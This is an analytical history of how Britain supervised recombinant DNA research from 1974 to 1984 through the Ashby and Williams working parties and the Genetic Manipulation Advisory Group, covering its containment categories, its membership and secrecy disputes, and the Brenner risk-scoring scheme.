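# Britain's Ashby Working Party and Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, 1974 to 1984

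## From the 1974 pause to a British safety code

Between 1974 and 1984 Britain supervised the joining of DNA from different organisms, then a new kind of laboratory work, through a series of expert committees. Lord Ashby, a botanist and Master of Clare College, Cambridge, chaired the first, a temporary working party which concluded within five months that the work should continue. A second working party, under Sir Robert Williams, wrote a safety code in 1975 and 1976. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), a standing committee with lay members, then advised on proposed experiments one at a time until the government abolished it in 1984. The danger was a conjecture at the start, so the episode is an obvious place to look for a precedent when people suspect that a technology is dangerous but can't yet measure the danger.

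### What the scientists feared

By the early 1970s biochemists could cut DNA at specific short sequences, using proteins called restriction enzymes that recognise them. Some of these enzymes leave a single-stranded tail on each piece, and two pieces with matching tails stick together whatever organisms they came from. So a researcher could open a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries separately from its chromosome), splice in a foreign fragment and put the ring back into a bacterium, which then copied the fragment each time it divided. DNA joined in this way is known as recombinant DNA, and British officials called the work genetic manipulation.

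The bacterium was usually a laboratory strain of *Escherichia coli* called K-12. By mid-1974 researchers had used *E. coli* to copy DNA from a frog and from fruit flies, and several groups were planning to copy DNA from viruses and other animals. In July the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists, acting for the US National Academy of Sciences, published a letter of about a page, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They were worried about the choice of bacterium because strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. A DNA fragment that left the laboratory in somebody's intestine might therefore spread widely, with unpredictable effects.

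Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to hold off two types of experiment. Type 1 experiments would build plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or an ability to make toxins, that those bacteria did not already have. Type 2 experiments would link DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other DNA that copies itself. The group asked only that scientists carefully weigh any plans to insert ordinary animal DNA into bacteria, because much animal DNA contains sequences that also occur in tumour viruses. It also called for an international meeting early in 1975 and asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to set up an advisory committee. The group acknowledged that its concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that the pause would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

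Not everyone in Europe trusted the motives behind the request. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) quote the Zürich molecular biologist Charles Weissmann, who remembered a colleague complaining of "a closed shop" in which the Americans, who had the first results, would probably go on exploring them while a moratorium kept everyone else out.

### Why Britain moved within days

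*Nature* printed the Berg letter on 19 July 1974, a week before it appeared in *Science*. Just over a week later, Britain had the first European committee of experts on the subject. The Medical Research Council (MRC), which ran many of the country's leading biological laboratories, acted even sooner. It had started planning its response before publication, because members of Berg's circle had been talking to British colleagues for months, and in July it sent its laboratory directors confidential letters that in effect banned the experiments Berg's group had questioned. Taylor, an official of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, notes in a later history, *Regulatory Oversight of the Use of Genetically Modified Organisms*, that the American advisory committee, by contrast, did not meet until the end of February 1975.

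Advance warning explains part of the speed, and a 1973 smallpox outbreak in London explains much of the rest. On 28 February 1973 a young technician at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine watched someone in another laboratory harvest smallpox virus. She fell ill on 11 March. Five days later she entered a public ward with suspected meningitis, and doctors did not suspect smallpox until 23 March, according to the minister's account in Hansard (1973), the official record of Parliament. By then a couple visiting another patient on the ward had caught the disease. Both died, though the technician recovered. Luck played a large part in the detection. The technician's superior was worried and took a skin sample during visiting hours, and a social worker who read about smallpox in the newspaper made the connection to the couple.

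The virus was well known and caused a distinctive rash, yet it went unrecognised for twelve days. A gut bacterium carrying an unfamiliar gene could be much harder to spot, particularly if the gene had no effect until long after the bacterium escaped.

The outbreak also meant that British officials were already dealing with laboratory escapes when the Berg letter appeared. Hansard (1973) shows that by November 1973 the government had appointed an expert group under Sir George Godber, until that year England's chief medical officer, to decide whether laboratories needed further precautions against organisms that cause communicable disease. Hansard (1974) records that the committee of inquiry into the outbreak published its findings on 18 June 1974. The Berg letter followed only a month later.

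### The Ashby working party

Ashby's party reported to the Advisory Board for the Research Councils, which advised ministers on science funding. Its remit was to assess the "potential benefits and potential hazards" of techniques for altering the genes of micro-organisms. Eleven scientists sat on the party. One member, Williams, was the director of the Public Health Laboratory Service and also sat on Godber's party.

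The board had hoped for an opinion before the autumn, but the molecular biologist Sydney Brenner's written submission in *Evidence for the Ashby Working Party* (Brenner, 1974) is dated 26 September. Cassata and de Chadarevian describe Brenner both as a witness and as a member of the committee, but he seems to have been only a witness. In a letter to Berg on 20 November, Brenner (1974) called the committee "they" and had heard only unofficially that it would conclude that all experiments could go ahead under normal bacteriological containment. He also passed on word that Michael Stoker and Hans Kornberg were doing the drafting.

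Ashby had already given Berg an outline in a letter of 5 November (Ashby, 1974). He reported a consensus that the pause had been useful and that laboratories could reduce the hazard in two ways. One was physical containment, which meant using the rooms, equipment and working habits already in place for dangerous microbes. The other was to build mutations into the bacterium so that it could not live in humans. Ashby called this "disarming the bug", and it was later known as biological containment.

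The government published the report in January 1975. Fred Mulley, the education and science secretary, summarised it for Parliament that August in a statement printed in Hansard (1975). The working party thought the moratorium should be "no more than a pause". It wanted the techniques to continue under rigorous safeguards because they might bring great benefits. It called for an agreed code of practice, a central advisory service and proper training, and recommended that laboratories appoint on-site biological safety officers to advise on precautions. It thought a statutory system of control would be "unreasonably difficult" to introduce.

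### How well the report stands up

Bernard Dixon, the editor of *New Scientist*, responded with a leading article headed "Not Good Enough". *Tailored genes* (Dixon, 1975), his column for *The Spectator*, was kinder about the details and praised the safety officers and the plain prose. But he found it extraordinary that a committee could confirm the hazards, suggest ways to abolish the risk from the main class of experiment, and then decline to support even a temporary halt while those methods were developed. An international conference on the subject was only weeks away.

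This is a fair reading of the report. It matters less for what happened in British laboratories, because while the working party endorsed continuing, others were keeping the riskiest experiments on hold. The MRC's restrictions stayed in place, and in August 1975 Mulley was still asking scientists to avoid work "already identified as involving potentially serious hazard".

A bigger gap was that Ashby's party never ranked recombinant DNA experiments by the precautions they needed, though it wrote about degrees of hazard among disease-causing microbes in general. It left the choice of precautions to each laboratory's safety officer and did not discuss what would qualify a person for that job. Many of the people moving into the field had no training in medical microbiology. *Nature* asked in an editorial whether anyone could impose the disciplines of institutions that handle pathogens every day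 on scientists and technicians unused to them.

Some of the reasoning was also loose. The working party suggested that the drama that follows a failure of containment shows "how rare such failures are". At most it shows that noticed failures are rare, and the London outbreak was very nearly not noticed in time. The working party also said that safeguards would be patently unreasonable for most experiments on plants, for example, which overlooks the possibility of infecting crops.

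The witnesses also had an interest in the outcome. Only a handful of scientists in the world were doing this work in 1974, and most of those who gave evidence expected to take it up. But it's hard to see who else could have explained the technique, and the witnesses did include the bacteriologist E. S. Anderson, whose knowledge of plasmids and of how gut infections spread was directly relevant to the danger. A stronger criticism is that the working party relied on its witnesses' knowledge when both the risks and the benefits were guesses. It listed the hazards and benefits and judged that the benefits outweighed the hazards, without explaining how it had compared them.

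Ashby's party mentioned germ warfare "only in passing because it is not within our remit". This is odd, because a remit to assess potential hazards would seem to cover deliberate misuse, and the party said it could imagine malicious uses.

Ashby had a reply to much of this. The November letter to Berg described the report as a paper for discussion by experts, explicitly not a final statement of policy, and Ashby hoped to feed a British consensus into the American conference. This is a good defence of the missing ranking, since five months was not long and a later group could do the detailed work, as one did. It doesn't explain why the party closed the subject of germ warfare, which a discussion paper could easily have left open. It is also hard to reconcile with the party's verdict that, given precautions, the hazards "need not cause public concern". If the report was meant to start a public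 discussion, it mostly failed. Dixon found the press coverage remarkably restrained, and Mulley told Parliament that the comments had come mainly from scientific bodies, which generally agreed with the working party but differed over whether statutory control was desirable or feasible.

### Asilomar and the pressure to resume

The international meeting, which Brenner helped organise, took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 24–27 February 1975. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, counts 155 participants, including 51 from institutions outside the United States and 21 from the news media. On the last day the participants went through a draft statement section by section and voted by show of hands. An overwhelming majority agreed that most of the work could proceed under safeguards.

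That was Ashby's conclusion too, but the Asilomar participants went further. They matched levels of containment to types of experiment, which the Ashby party had not tried to do, and treated both physical and biological containment as an essential part of every experimental plan. They also judged a few experiments too dangerous to do in any existing facility. They agreed to start with strict standards and adjust them as knowledge of the risks improved. In July the European scientists who had attended on behalf of the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading researchers, recommended that laboratories use the Ashby and Asilomar reports together as interim guidance.

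About a hundred British scientists met in Oxford over the weekend of 12 July 1975, with the press excluded, and several spoke of the pressure to resume work. *Nature* criticised the secrecy and reported an admission at the meeting that some scientists had already begun. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, an American government history, says that every laboratory observed the moratorium. These accounts may not conflict, since the Asilomar conference had already cleared much of the work to proceed with precautions. But British laboratories had no national code specifying which precautions to take.

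### The Williams working party

Mulley announced the second working party on 6 August 1975. Williams and his colleagues were to draft a code of practice, make recommendations for a central advisory service and for training, and consider whether the controls that Godber's party had proposed for dangerous pathogens should apply to some of the new experiments. Four members of the new party, including Williams, had served under Godber.

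Dixon (1975) thought even this brief too narrow. *Tinkering with genes* argued that technical safeguards against accidents only partly met the public's disquiet, and that debate about the social wisdom of genetic engineering had "scarcely begun". Williams's party had no instruction to consider whether genetic engineering was socially wise.

Trade unionists had a more practical objection. The Association of Scientific, Technical and Managerial Staffs (ASTMS) represented laboratory workers, who would be the first exposed if anything went wrong. In December the Labour MP Doug Hoyle asked why the union had no seat. Mulley replied that a small group of experts could best tackle the problem, and that neither unions nor management had members on it (Hansard, 1975). He promised full consultation, and Williams's party took evidence from trade unions, the Confederation of British Industry, government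 departments and polytechnic directors as well as scientists, a much broader range than Ashby had heard. ASTMS used the opportunity to press for a central committee with union members.

### Four categories, and who assigned them

The draft code set out four categories of physical containment, from I (least strict) to IV (strictest). The American rules, which the NIH issued in June 1976, also had four levels, P1 to P4, but drew the lines between them in different places. Both countries used much the same measures. *The human rights implications of the genetic manipulation of microbes*, a 1976 report for the United Nations, divides these into laboratory discipline, such as a ban on eating and the proper destruction of experimental material, and laboratory design, such as rooms kept below outside air pressure so that air flows inwards.

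| American level | Broadly, what it required | Nearest British category |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Good practice on an open bench | None |
| P2 | Limited access, and cabinets for work likely to create airborne droplets | Category I, which was stricter |
| P3 | A controlled area with inward airflow | Category II |
| None | | Category III |
| P4 | An isolated unit with airlocks, special clothing and a shower on leaving | Category IV |

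So the most lenient British category was stricter than the second American level, and Britain had an extra level just below the top. The British code was looser in that it prohibited no experiments, whereas the Americans banned some outright.

The two countries also treated disabled bacteria differently. The NIH graded biological containment and specified which grade went with which level of physical containment. Williams's party agreed that a safer bacterium, or purer DNA, could justify moving an experiment to a lower category, but it would not set general rules for doing so, saying that these "cannot be absolutely defined without reference to the individual experiment".

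That sentence explains most of the British system. An American researcher could look up a proposed experiment in a long published list and find the containment it needed. Williams's party gave a few examples, as a guide only, and proposed that every laboratory send its plans to a central advisory group, which would assign the category. The party began by comparing the experiments with known pathogens, which are few and behave in ways microbiologists understand, so a committee can attach standard precautions to a list of names. Recombinant DNA experiments could combine almost anything with almost anything else, so each needed its own assessment. A central group could also consider factors no list could contain, such as the laboratory's facilities and the training of its technicians and safety officer. Over time its decisions would build up a kind of case law. If an experiment turned out to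 be safer than feared, the group could assign the next one to a lower category, whereas the Americans would have to revise their guidelines.

The drawback was that nobody could know the answer without asking, and much came to depend on one committee's judgement. The NIH considered central screening too cumbersome for a country the size of the United States, where some states and cities also wanted stricter rules of their own. EMBO's advisory committee at first favoured the American guidelines for western Europe, but after comparing them with the British document in September 1976 it left the decision to each country, Cassata and de Chadarevian report, while a committee of the European Science Foundation, a body led by national research councils and academies, recommended the British one.

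Williams's working party also corrected Ashby's on two points. It called for suitable containment in plant experiments, and it found a legal basis for control that the earlier group had overlooked. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 allowed ministers to make safety regulations for all kinds of workplaces, including laboratories. The commission that would propose those regulations came into being on 31 July 1974, within days of Ashby's appointment. Under the Act, statutory control needed only a set of regulations, though it may have looked unreasonably difficult to people who imagined a special law on genetics.

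Mulley described the resulting plan to Parliament on 5 August 1976, in a statement printed in Hansard (1976). Laboratories would start experiments only with the central group's knowledge and agreement. The scheme would be voluntary at first, so it could begin at once. Regulations under the 1974 Act would later oblige laboratories to notify the group before they began experiments. The government could decide on any stronger statutory control based on experience. Mulley accepted the general principles and promised to appoint the group's members as quickly as possible.

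## How GMAG reviewed experiments

In November 1976 Shirley Williams, Mulley's successor as education secretary, told Parliament that Sir Gordon Wolstenholme, director of the CIBA Foundation, a scientific charity, would chair the new group. The Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group first met in December. Its terms of reference, printed in Hansard (1976), required GMAG to vet proposals, keep reassessing the risks as techniques changed, maintain records of containment facilities and safety officers' qualifications, and report at least once a year.

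### Nineteen members

GMAG had a chairman, eight scientific and medical experts, four trade unionists, four representatives of the public interest and two of management. Russell (1984), in *The international politics and operational control of potentially dangerous technology*, points out that it was very unusual for scientific experts to be a minority on a body supervising the safety of research. Shirley Williams wanted this because so few people in Britain worked on genetic manipulation that a committee full of them would in effect have been regulating its own members.

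Some members still had a stake in the work. Hansard's *Written Answers To Questions* (1978) records that two worked for private chemical or pharmaceutical firms and two consulted for private firms. The first list of members also included the director of the Microbiological Research Establishment at Porton Down, a government laboratory that submitted its own experiments to GMAG.

ASTMS got the union seats on GMAG that it had asked Williams's working party for. The union had taken up the subject early because one of its members, the biochemist R. Williamson, had contacts in the United States. Donna Haber of ASTMS saw a chance to prevent harm, whereas the union was more used to going to court afterwards. The Trades Union Congress (TUC), the national federation of unions, recommended the union members, and the university teachers' union failed to win its backing for a seat. Wolstenholme tended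 to wait while the union members consulted their organisations. *Risk and regulatory culture* (Huzair, 2020) reports that William Henderson, who succeeded him as chairman in January 1979, promised scientists fewer delays and refused to give the unions time to consult.

It was less clear whom the public-interest members represented. The Department of Education and Science (DES) chose them without publishing any criteria. This became a problem after GMAG's first two years, when the department asked one of them, Jerome Ravetz, to stand down. Ravetz taught the history and philosophy of science at Leeds, had been particularly active on the group and sometimes criticised the way the controls worked. He wanted to stay. The department said it needed new appointments to "ensure the balance and continuity" of the group. But two of the other public-interest members were already keen to leave, so without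 Ravetz only one of the original four remained. Lay members also needed time to learn the technical issues, so continuity was, if anything, a reason to keep him. This doesn't prove that the department was getting rid of a critic, but outsiders couldn't check without published criteria.

Some scientists disliked the appointments for the opposite reason. S. J. Pirt, a professor at Queen Elizabeth College in London, wanted seats for the main scientific societies and complained of civil servants "trying to have their own way as usual".

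### From the laboratory to the inspector

A laboratory proposing an experiment had to have a biological safety officer, a supervisory medical officer and a safety committee with staff representatives. In June 1978 Shirley Williams told Parliament that every laboratory had its medical officer, and that all but one institution had a separate safety committee for each of its establishments.

A laboratory sent its plans to GMAG. The members considered the laboratory and its staff as well as the experiment, and advised which of the four containment categories to use. So in principle, two laboratories could propose the same experiment and get different advice. GMAG also sent all the laboratories regular notes on its procedures.

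Category III or IV work could not start until the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which inspected workplaces and enforced safety law, had visited the laboratory. These first inspections were thorough. The inspectors interviewed the safety committee and the employees' representatives and encouraged them to monitor the work afterwards. GMAG often took part in the visits. The HSE could also visit any laboratory unannounced, whatever its category.

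By mid-February 1978, while the scheme was still voluntary, GMAG had received 102 proposals from 27 centres, including industrial laboratories.

| Containment category | Proposals | HSE inspection before work began |
|---|---|---|
| I | 31 | Not required |
| II | 40 | Not required |
| III | 27 | Required |
| IV | 4 | Required |

About 70% of the proposals fell into categories that needed no inspection in advance. This was the weakest part of the system, because a researcher with clearance for Category II could alter the experiment until it belonged in Category III without telling anyone. The HSE thought researchers were unlikely to be so irresponsible, and it also pointed to its unannounced visits. Scientists' need to publish gave some further protection, since a paper could expose a breach.

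Experiments are published only after they are done, though, and companies may not publish theirs at all. By January 1979 the HSE had only three specialist inspectors for genetic manipulation, though they could call on its general inspectors and medical advisers, and it had no formal programme of return visits. Irresponsible behaviour was also plausible. In June 1978 the Labour MP Leo Abse asked about a concern, which he attributed to GMAG, that a small minority of molecular biologists had made clear their disregard for the recommended safeguards and training. Shirley Williams did not dispute this, but replied that GMAG took training into account and that notification would soon be compulsory.

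Arrangements for plant experiments were also incomplete. Two years after the Williams working party had asked for suitable containment, GMAG's sub-committee on plant experiments had met once, and the agriculture departments were still considering what facilities the work needed.

### A definition that covered yoghurt

The voluntary period lasted about twenty months, and the first attempt at regulations went badly. The Williams report came out three months late so that the Health and Safety Commission (HSC), which proposed workplace safety rules, could publish a consultation paper on the same day. The HSC's draft required people to notify the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) before doing anything that was meant or likely to change "the genetic constitution of any organism". Read literally, this covered ordinary breeding and standard methods geneticists had used for years, and it could even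 extend to spraying roses with pesticide, making yoghurt and having children. Huzair quotes Roger Lewin of *New Scientist*, who reported "gloom, anger and fear" among the country's genetic manipulators.

The other main objection was over who would be in charge. Williams's party had envisaged a close link between laboratories and GMAG, but under the HSC's draft, laboratories would report to the HSE, and GMAG would assess the proposals as the HSE's adviser. Lewin suspected manoeuvring between government departments, since the DES was responsible for GMAG and the Department of Employment for the HSC.

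Russell seems right that the scientists overreacted to a paper that invited criticism. The definition was bad, but a good one was hard to write. ASTMS also tried and failed, and the HSC settled on its final, much narrower version only after taking GMAG's advice. *U. K. Revises Rules on Gene Engineering*, by Stewart, describes a later proposal to revise the rules, which would have widened the definition to include putting recombinant DNA directly into a cell or organism.

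### Compulsory notification, optional advice

From 1 August 1978, the Health and Safety (Genetic Manipulation) Regulations required anyone planning an experiment to notify both the HSE and GMAG. The regulations extended the legal meaning of "work" so that they also covered people without an employer, such as research students.

But no regulation obliged a laboratory to follow GMAG's advice. The Williams working party had wanted experiments to go ahead only if the central group knew about them and agreed to them, but the law guaranteed only that the group was informed. Shirley Williams rather blurred this when she told Parliament that the HSE would have to ensure that laboratories had "sought and followed" the advice.

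A laboratory that ignored GMAG's advice would still have taken a legal risk. The HSE could take legal action under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and after an accident a court would probably have asked why the laboratory had disregarded expert advice. GMAG was advised to add a disclaimer in case the education secretary was held liable for its advice, although its members were willing to defend that advice in court. Abse asked about going further and licensing laboratories, but Shirley Williams thought this premature until the regulations had been tried.

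The regulations also covered only experiments, not the use of the resulting products. John Grant, an employment minister, said in Hansard (1978) that the 1974 Act already provided the means to protect people from those products.

British ministers could rely on the 1974 Act to make industry comply as well, which put Britain well ahead of the United States. The NIH guidelines applied only to research funded wholly or partly by the NIH or another agency that had adopted them, so they did not cover a company spending its own money. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills on recombinant DNA in 1977, but none passed.

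Before August 1978 companies could choose whether to notify GMAG, and some were slow to do so. GMAG discussed this with six companies, including ICI, Glaxo and Beecham, and with the pharmaceutical industry's trade association. Shirley Williams said she had no reason to suppose that any laboratory was failing to notify. Her statement isn't strong evidence that they all did, so the 102 proposals are best read as a count of those that laboratories chose to report.

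### Commercial secrets

Companies worried that describing an invention to GMAG might count as disclosing it, which would invalidate a later patent application. They also worried that the six members who came from management or the unions might have links with rival firms. All the members had signed the Official Secrets Act, but the Act protected government property and gave companies little protection. The union members refused to accept any secrecy agreement that could compromise their duty to the workers they represented. GMAG was under pressure to find an answer because multinational companies could take their research abroad.

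Wolstenholme set up a sub-committee to look for a procedure. By June 1978 it had a chairman and 13 members, and ten of the 13 worked for pharmaceutical and chemical firms. On 16 December 1977 GMAG adopted a scheme for a trial period of six months:

1. The proposer, who could be a company or an academic, asked GMAG to treat certain information as sensitive, and the chairman decided whether to agree.
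2. Members declared any other interests that could affect their judgement.
3. Those with a conflict of interest withdrew and received no information about the proposal.
4. The others could see the details once they had signed a declaration of confidentiality, which they could break only with the proposer's permission.

GMAG also obtained an assurance that sending it a proposal would not count as prior disclosure under patent law.

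The TUC's nominees abstained in the vote, and by 20 January 1978 they had not signed the declaration, as Shirley Williams confirmed in Hansard (1978). She was answering an MP who asked why Wolstenholme had "banned" them. This was closer to a boycott than a ban, since a member with no conflict of interest was free to sign. Either way, GMAG could assess a sensitive proposal without anyone who represented laboratory workers. A change in July 1978 may have eased the disagreement. Huzair reports that a section of the 1974 Act then replaced the Official Secrets Act in governing what members could reveal, and that it allowed disclosure when health was at risk.

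After a year GMAG called the scheme "not ideal" but said that industry had cooperated with reasonable goodwill. The genetic engineering sub-committee of the House of Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology began taking evidence in December 1978 and pressed witnesses on whether the scheme compromised safety. Shirley Williams defended it as "probably the furthest any country has gone" in trying to regulate private research in such a commercial field. The sub-committee still thought it might be unsound for GMAG to have "apparently first and second class members".

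Russell sides with the minister. He notes that few proposals used the scheme, and argues that the union members were unlikely to assess technical details anyway and could at least guarantee that somebody had. The first point is a good one, but the second is too broad, because if union members had nothing to add when they read a proposal, it's hard to see why they should have read any. Shirley Williams's comparison with other countries doesn't settle whether the assessments were sound. On balance, though, the compromise looks defensible, because the realistic alternative was probably to leave companies outside the system, as the Americans had, and the HSE still had to inspect before any sensitive work in Categories III and IV.

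### Closed meetings and a department with two jobs

A general election was approaching when the sub-committee issued the select committee's 1979 report as an interim measure, so the report had only four pages, plus 263 of evidence and appendices. The Conservatives won the election and disbanded the select committee. The committee had wanted better arrangements for industry, but it also feared that the controls would put British researchers at a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

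The sub-committee also objected to the DES as the lead department, because the DES had the job of promoting research. It would have preferred a bigger role for the Department of Health and Social Security (DHSS). It grew more suspicious when a DES memorandum referred to what other departments had said in theirs. N. T. Hardyman, a senior DES official, denied collusion and said the departments had coordinated to give the most helpful description they could.

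The charge is partly justified. The DES appointed GMAG's members and had an interest in the work going ahead, which makes its handling of Ravetz look worse. But the charge doesn't apply to inspection, since the HSE answered to a different department and had no duty to promote the research.

The MPs were also startled by how little GMAG thought it should discuss. The sub-committee's chairman, Arthur Palmer, was surprised that nobody had asked GMAG to consider the wider aspects of the science. Mark Richmond, a bacteriologist on GMAG, replied that members had agreed early on not to address the scientific merit of proposals or the social consequences of the work. Dixon had complained in 1975 that the Williams working party's brief was too narrow, and GMAG had now chosen much the same limits for itself. France set up a separate ethics committee, but it considered only cases the technical committee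 referred to it, and in practice it did little.

GMAG met in private, while the equivalent American committee held open meetings. Russell quotes the historian Susan Wright, who wrote that under the Official Secrets Act the British committees had "not even an illusion of openness". Scientists also complained, including Robert Pritchard, a British professor, who said in April 1979 that GMAG reached its decisions "with all the openness of a papal enclave".

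Russell answers that Britain had representation where the Americans had publicity, and that people trusted GMAG partly because unions had seats and their members could report back. This argument works for the unions but not for the public-interest members, who had no organisation to report to. Commercial confidentiality was a reason to discuss a company's experiment in private, but hardly a reason to hide the general principles. Secrecy also undercut one of the main arguments for judging experiments individually. Williams's working party had expected GMAG's decisions to build up into case law, but scientists couldn't learn much from it without seeing the reasoning.

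### The Birmingham smallpox death

Smallpox broke out at the University of Birmingham in August 1978, and a photographer who worked there later died of it. Professor Henry Bedson, who headed the university's smallpox laboratory, took his own life.

The Dangerous Pathogens Advisory Group (DPAG), a separate committee for known dangerous microbes that followed from the Godber working party, was responsible for supervising the laboratory. The DHSS ran DPAG, which consisted of a small group of experts and had no union members. A DPAG inspector had visited the laboratory in February 1976, when no smallpox work was under way. The laboratory had no airlock, shower, changing facilities or double autoclave (a type of steriliser). The inspector spent most of the visit discussing smallpox work in general, and overlooked these deficiencies because Bedson had a reputation as an experienced and safety-conscious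 virologist. The official inquiry later criticised the inspector for failing to examine the laboratory and its planned techniques properly.

The laboratory was also under pressure from the World Health Organization, whose recognition Bedson needed. The organisation had told him that it would stop supporting the work after 1978, and he sped up to meet the deadline. Three of its inspectors criticised the safety procedures, but it let the work continue until the deadline.

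ASTMS published its copy of the inquiry's confidential report, and calls soon followed to rebuild DPAG on GMAG's model. In December 1978 DPAG's critics won the offer of a single union seat, and DPAG was later reformed more widely. Mark Carlisle, then the Conservative spokesman on education and science, by contrast had faith in experts and was concerned about wider representation on either committee.

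Outsiders are probably less likely than colleagues to excuse a respected scientist, and deference clearly affected the 1976 visit, but that doesn't show that a committee like GMAG would have prevented the death. The failure happened during an inspection, and trade unionists on DPAG would most likely have read the same inspector's report. GMAG had also never faced a comparable test, since the hazards it reviewed were conjectural and smallpox was known to kill.

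The difference in inspection probably mattered more than the difference in membership. For Category III and IV genetic manipulation, Britain relied on professional HSE inspectors who interviewed the staff as well as the scientist in charge. But the HSE's system shared one weakness with that of DPAG, whose inspector saw the Birmingham laboratory when there was no smallpox work to observe. The HSE had no formal programme of return visits, so it too could have approved a laboratory and missed what happened there later.

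## How risk was scored and the rules relaxed

GMAG inherited its first method of rating experiments from the Williams working party. The method relied largely on how closely the inserted DNA was related to human DNA, so DNA from a mammal generally needed stricter containment than DNA from an insect. The American rules followed the same principle. This made some sense because mammalian DNA is more likely than insect DNA to contain viruses that can infect people, and mammalian hormones are more likely to affect the human body.

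Relatedness is a weak guide to harm. The bacterium that causes botulism is only very distantly related to humans, but its toxin gene is far more dangerous than the human gene for haemoglobin. The method also took little account of what researchers intended to do. A bacterium can copy a foreign gene without making the protein the gene encodes, and many researchers only wanted the copies.

*Are null segregants new combinations of heritable material*, a paper on the regulation of gene technology, credits Sydney Brenner with recommending graded risk categories to the Ashby working party. Brenner later proposed to GMAG a way of calculating the grades.

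### The Brenner scheme

GMAG published the scheme in *Nature* in November 1978 and invited comments. It borrowed from fault tree analysis, a method of working out how an accident could happen. The analyst breaks the accident into steps, estimates the probability of each one and multiplies the estimates together. GMAG wanted three estimates for every experiment:

1. **Access:** the probability that escaped organisms would enter somebody's body.
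2. **Expression:** the probability that the inserted gene would produce its protein.
3. **Damage:** the probability that the protein would harm the person.

The local safety committee supplied figures to the nearest order of magnitude. A technical panel of GMAG checked them, and GMAG then decided on the containment. At first GMAG ran the scheme alongside the old procedure as a trial.

Cottam describes in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology* how British regulators later used the scoring scheme. Assessors wrote each of the three factors as a negative power of ten and multiplied them, and the product corresponded directly to a containment level. By then, "access" meant the probability that the organism would colonise the body, and "expression" meant how much protein it was likely to make.

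Suppose two laboratories put the same hormone gene into the same weakened bacterium. One only wants copies of the gene, while the other wants the bacterium to make the hormone. The figures here are illustrative and don't come from GMAG.

| Factor | Gene only copied | Gene expressed |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Expression | 10⁻⁶ | 1 |
| Damage | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Product | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁹ |

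The second experiment scores a million times higher, although a method based on relatedness would treat the two alike. Academics who wanted DNA to study could therefore expect lower containment under the scheme. Companies stood to gain less, because they usually needed the protein.

In practice the scheme restricted industry less than this suggests. The US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, compared six countries in *Health, Safety, and Environmental Regulation* (1984). It found that Britain assigned the production of insulin and interferon, two of the products companies most wanted, to a lower containment level than the United States did. The damage factor is the likely reason, because a protein that does little harm in the gut can score low even if the bacterium makes a lot of it.

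### How far the numbers could be trusted

Nobody had good data for any of the three factors. *Nature* reported that different people scoring the same experiments produced markedly different figures but ranked the experiments in remarkably similar orders.

The agreement on ranking is encouraging because a committee could at least treat experiments consistently relative to one another. But the containment level depended on the absolute score. If one assessor's scores are all a thousand times lower than another's, their rankings will be identical, but they may choose different containment for every experiment. Assessors with similar training could also agree because they made the same mistakes.

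Someone also had to decide what score was low enough. Francis Rolleston, who was responsible for regulating this work in Canada, argued in 1979 that this was a decision for the public. Scientists would estimate the risk and how much each level of containment reduced it. The public would help to set the threshold of acceptable risk, taking into account the risks people accepted elsewhere. Any experiment that stayed above the threshold under maximum containment might have to be banned. Rolleston defended the use of relative rankings, but his argument shows a gap in the British scheme. Multiplying three probabilities can't determine what risk is acceptable, and GMAG made that judgement in private.

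Multiplication also gives the wrong answer if the assessor ignores how the factors affect each other. If the inserted gene makes a protein that helps the bacterium cling to the gut wall, for example, expression makes access more likely. If access rises from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ in the second experiment above, the true product is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the calculated figure. Ignoring such effects can also overstate the risk. *An International Approach to Biotechnology Safety*, a review for the United Nations Industrial Development Organization, reports the view of infectious disease experts that the changes needed to make an organism pathogenic would generally make it worse at surviving.

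The scheme had no separate factor for spread from one person to another. According to Cottam, the British committee that classified known pathogens did consider such spread, as well as whether a vaccine or treatment existed. The scheme's omission is surprising because Berg's group had worried about bacteria spreading widely, though it fits Huzair's account of British policy as concerned mainly with hazards at work. The score was based on harm to the human body, so it also did not cover harm to crops.

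British regulators kept the scheme for years after GMAG had gone, but eventually gave it up. The University of York's *Risk assessment & classification of GM activities*, guidance written under regulations of 2000, calls it no longer appropriate or sufficient. The guidance says that in many cases the scheme did not reliably indicate the containment needed, especially once genetic modifications became more complex. The scheme was designed for the narrower question of whether a foreign gene might make a particular host more hazardous, so it failed partly because people used it on experiments it didn't suit. But "many cases" suggests that the problem wasn't limited to the newest work.

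I think the scheme's real merit was that it made researchers explain how an experiment could hurt someone, which the relatedness method never did.

### What the experiments and workshops showed

Meanwhile, evidence was accumulating that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to cause an epidemic. In 1975 two British bacteriologists, H. Williams Smith and E. S. Anderson, published experiments in which volunteers swallowed the strain. It failed to settle in the gut and disappeared within days. This was directly relevant to Berg's fear, but a handful of volunteers can't rule out something that happens once in ten thousand times.

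In June 1977 the NIH held a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and invited experts on infectious disease as well as people who used the technique. They agreed unanimously that inserting random pieces of DNA from animals or other higher organisms into K-12 was virtually certain not to make it cause an epidemic. The workshop's chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported this in a letter to the director of the NIH, and scientists who wanted looser rules circulated the letter widely.

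The conclusion covered only random pieces of DNA, not a gene that someone had chosen for its effects and engineered the bacterium to express. It also concerned the risk of an epidemic and did not address the risk that a laboratory worker might fall ill.

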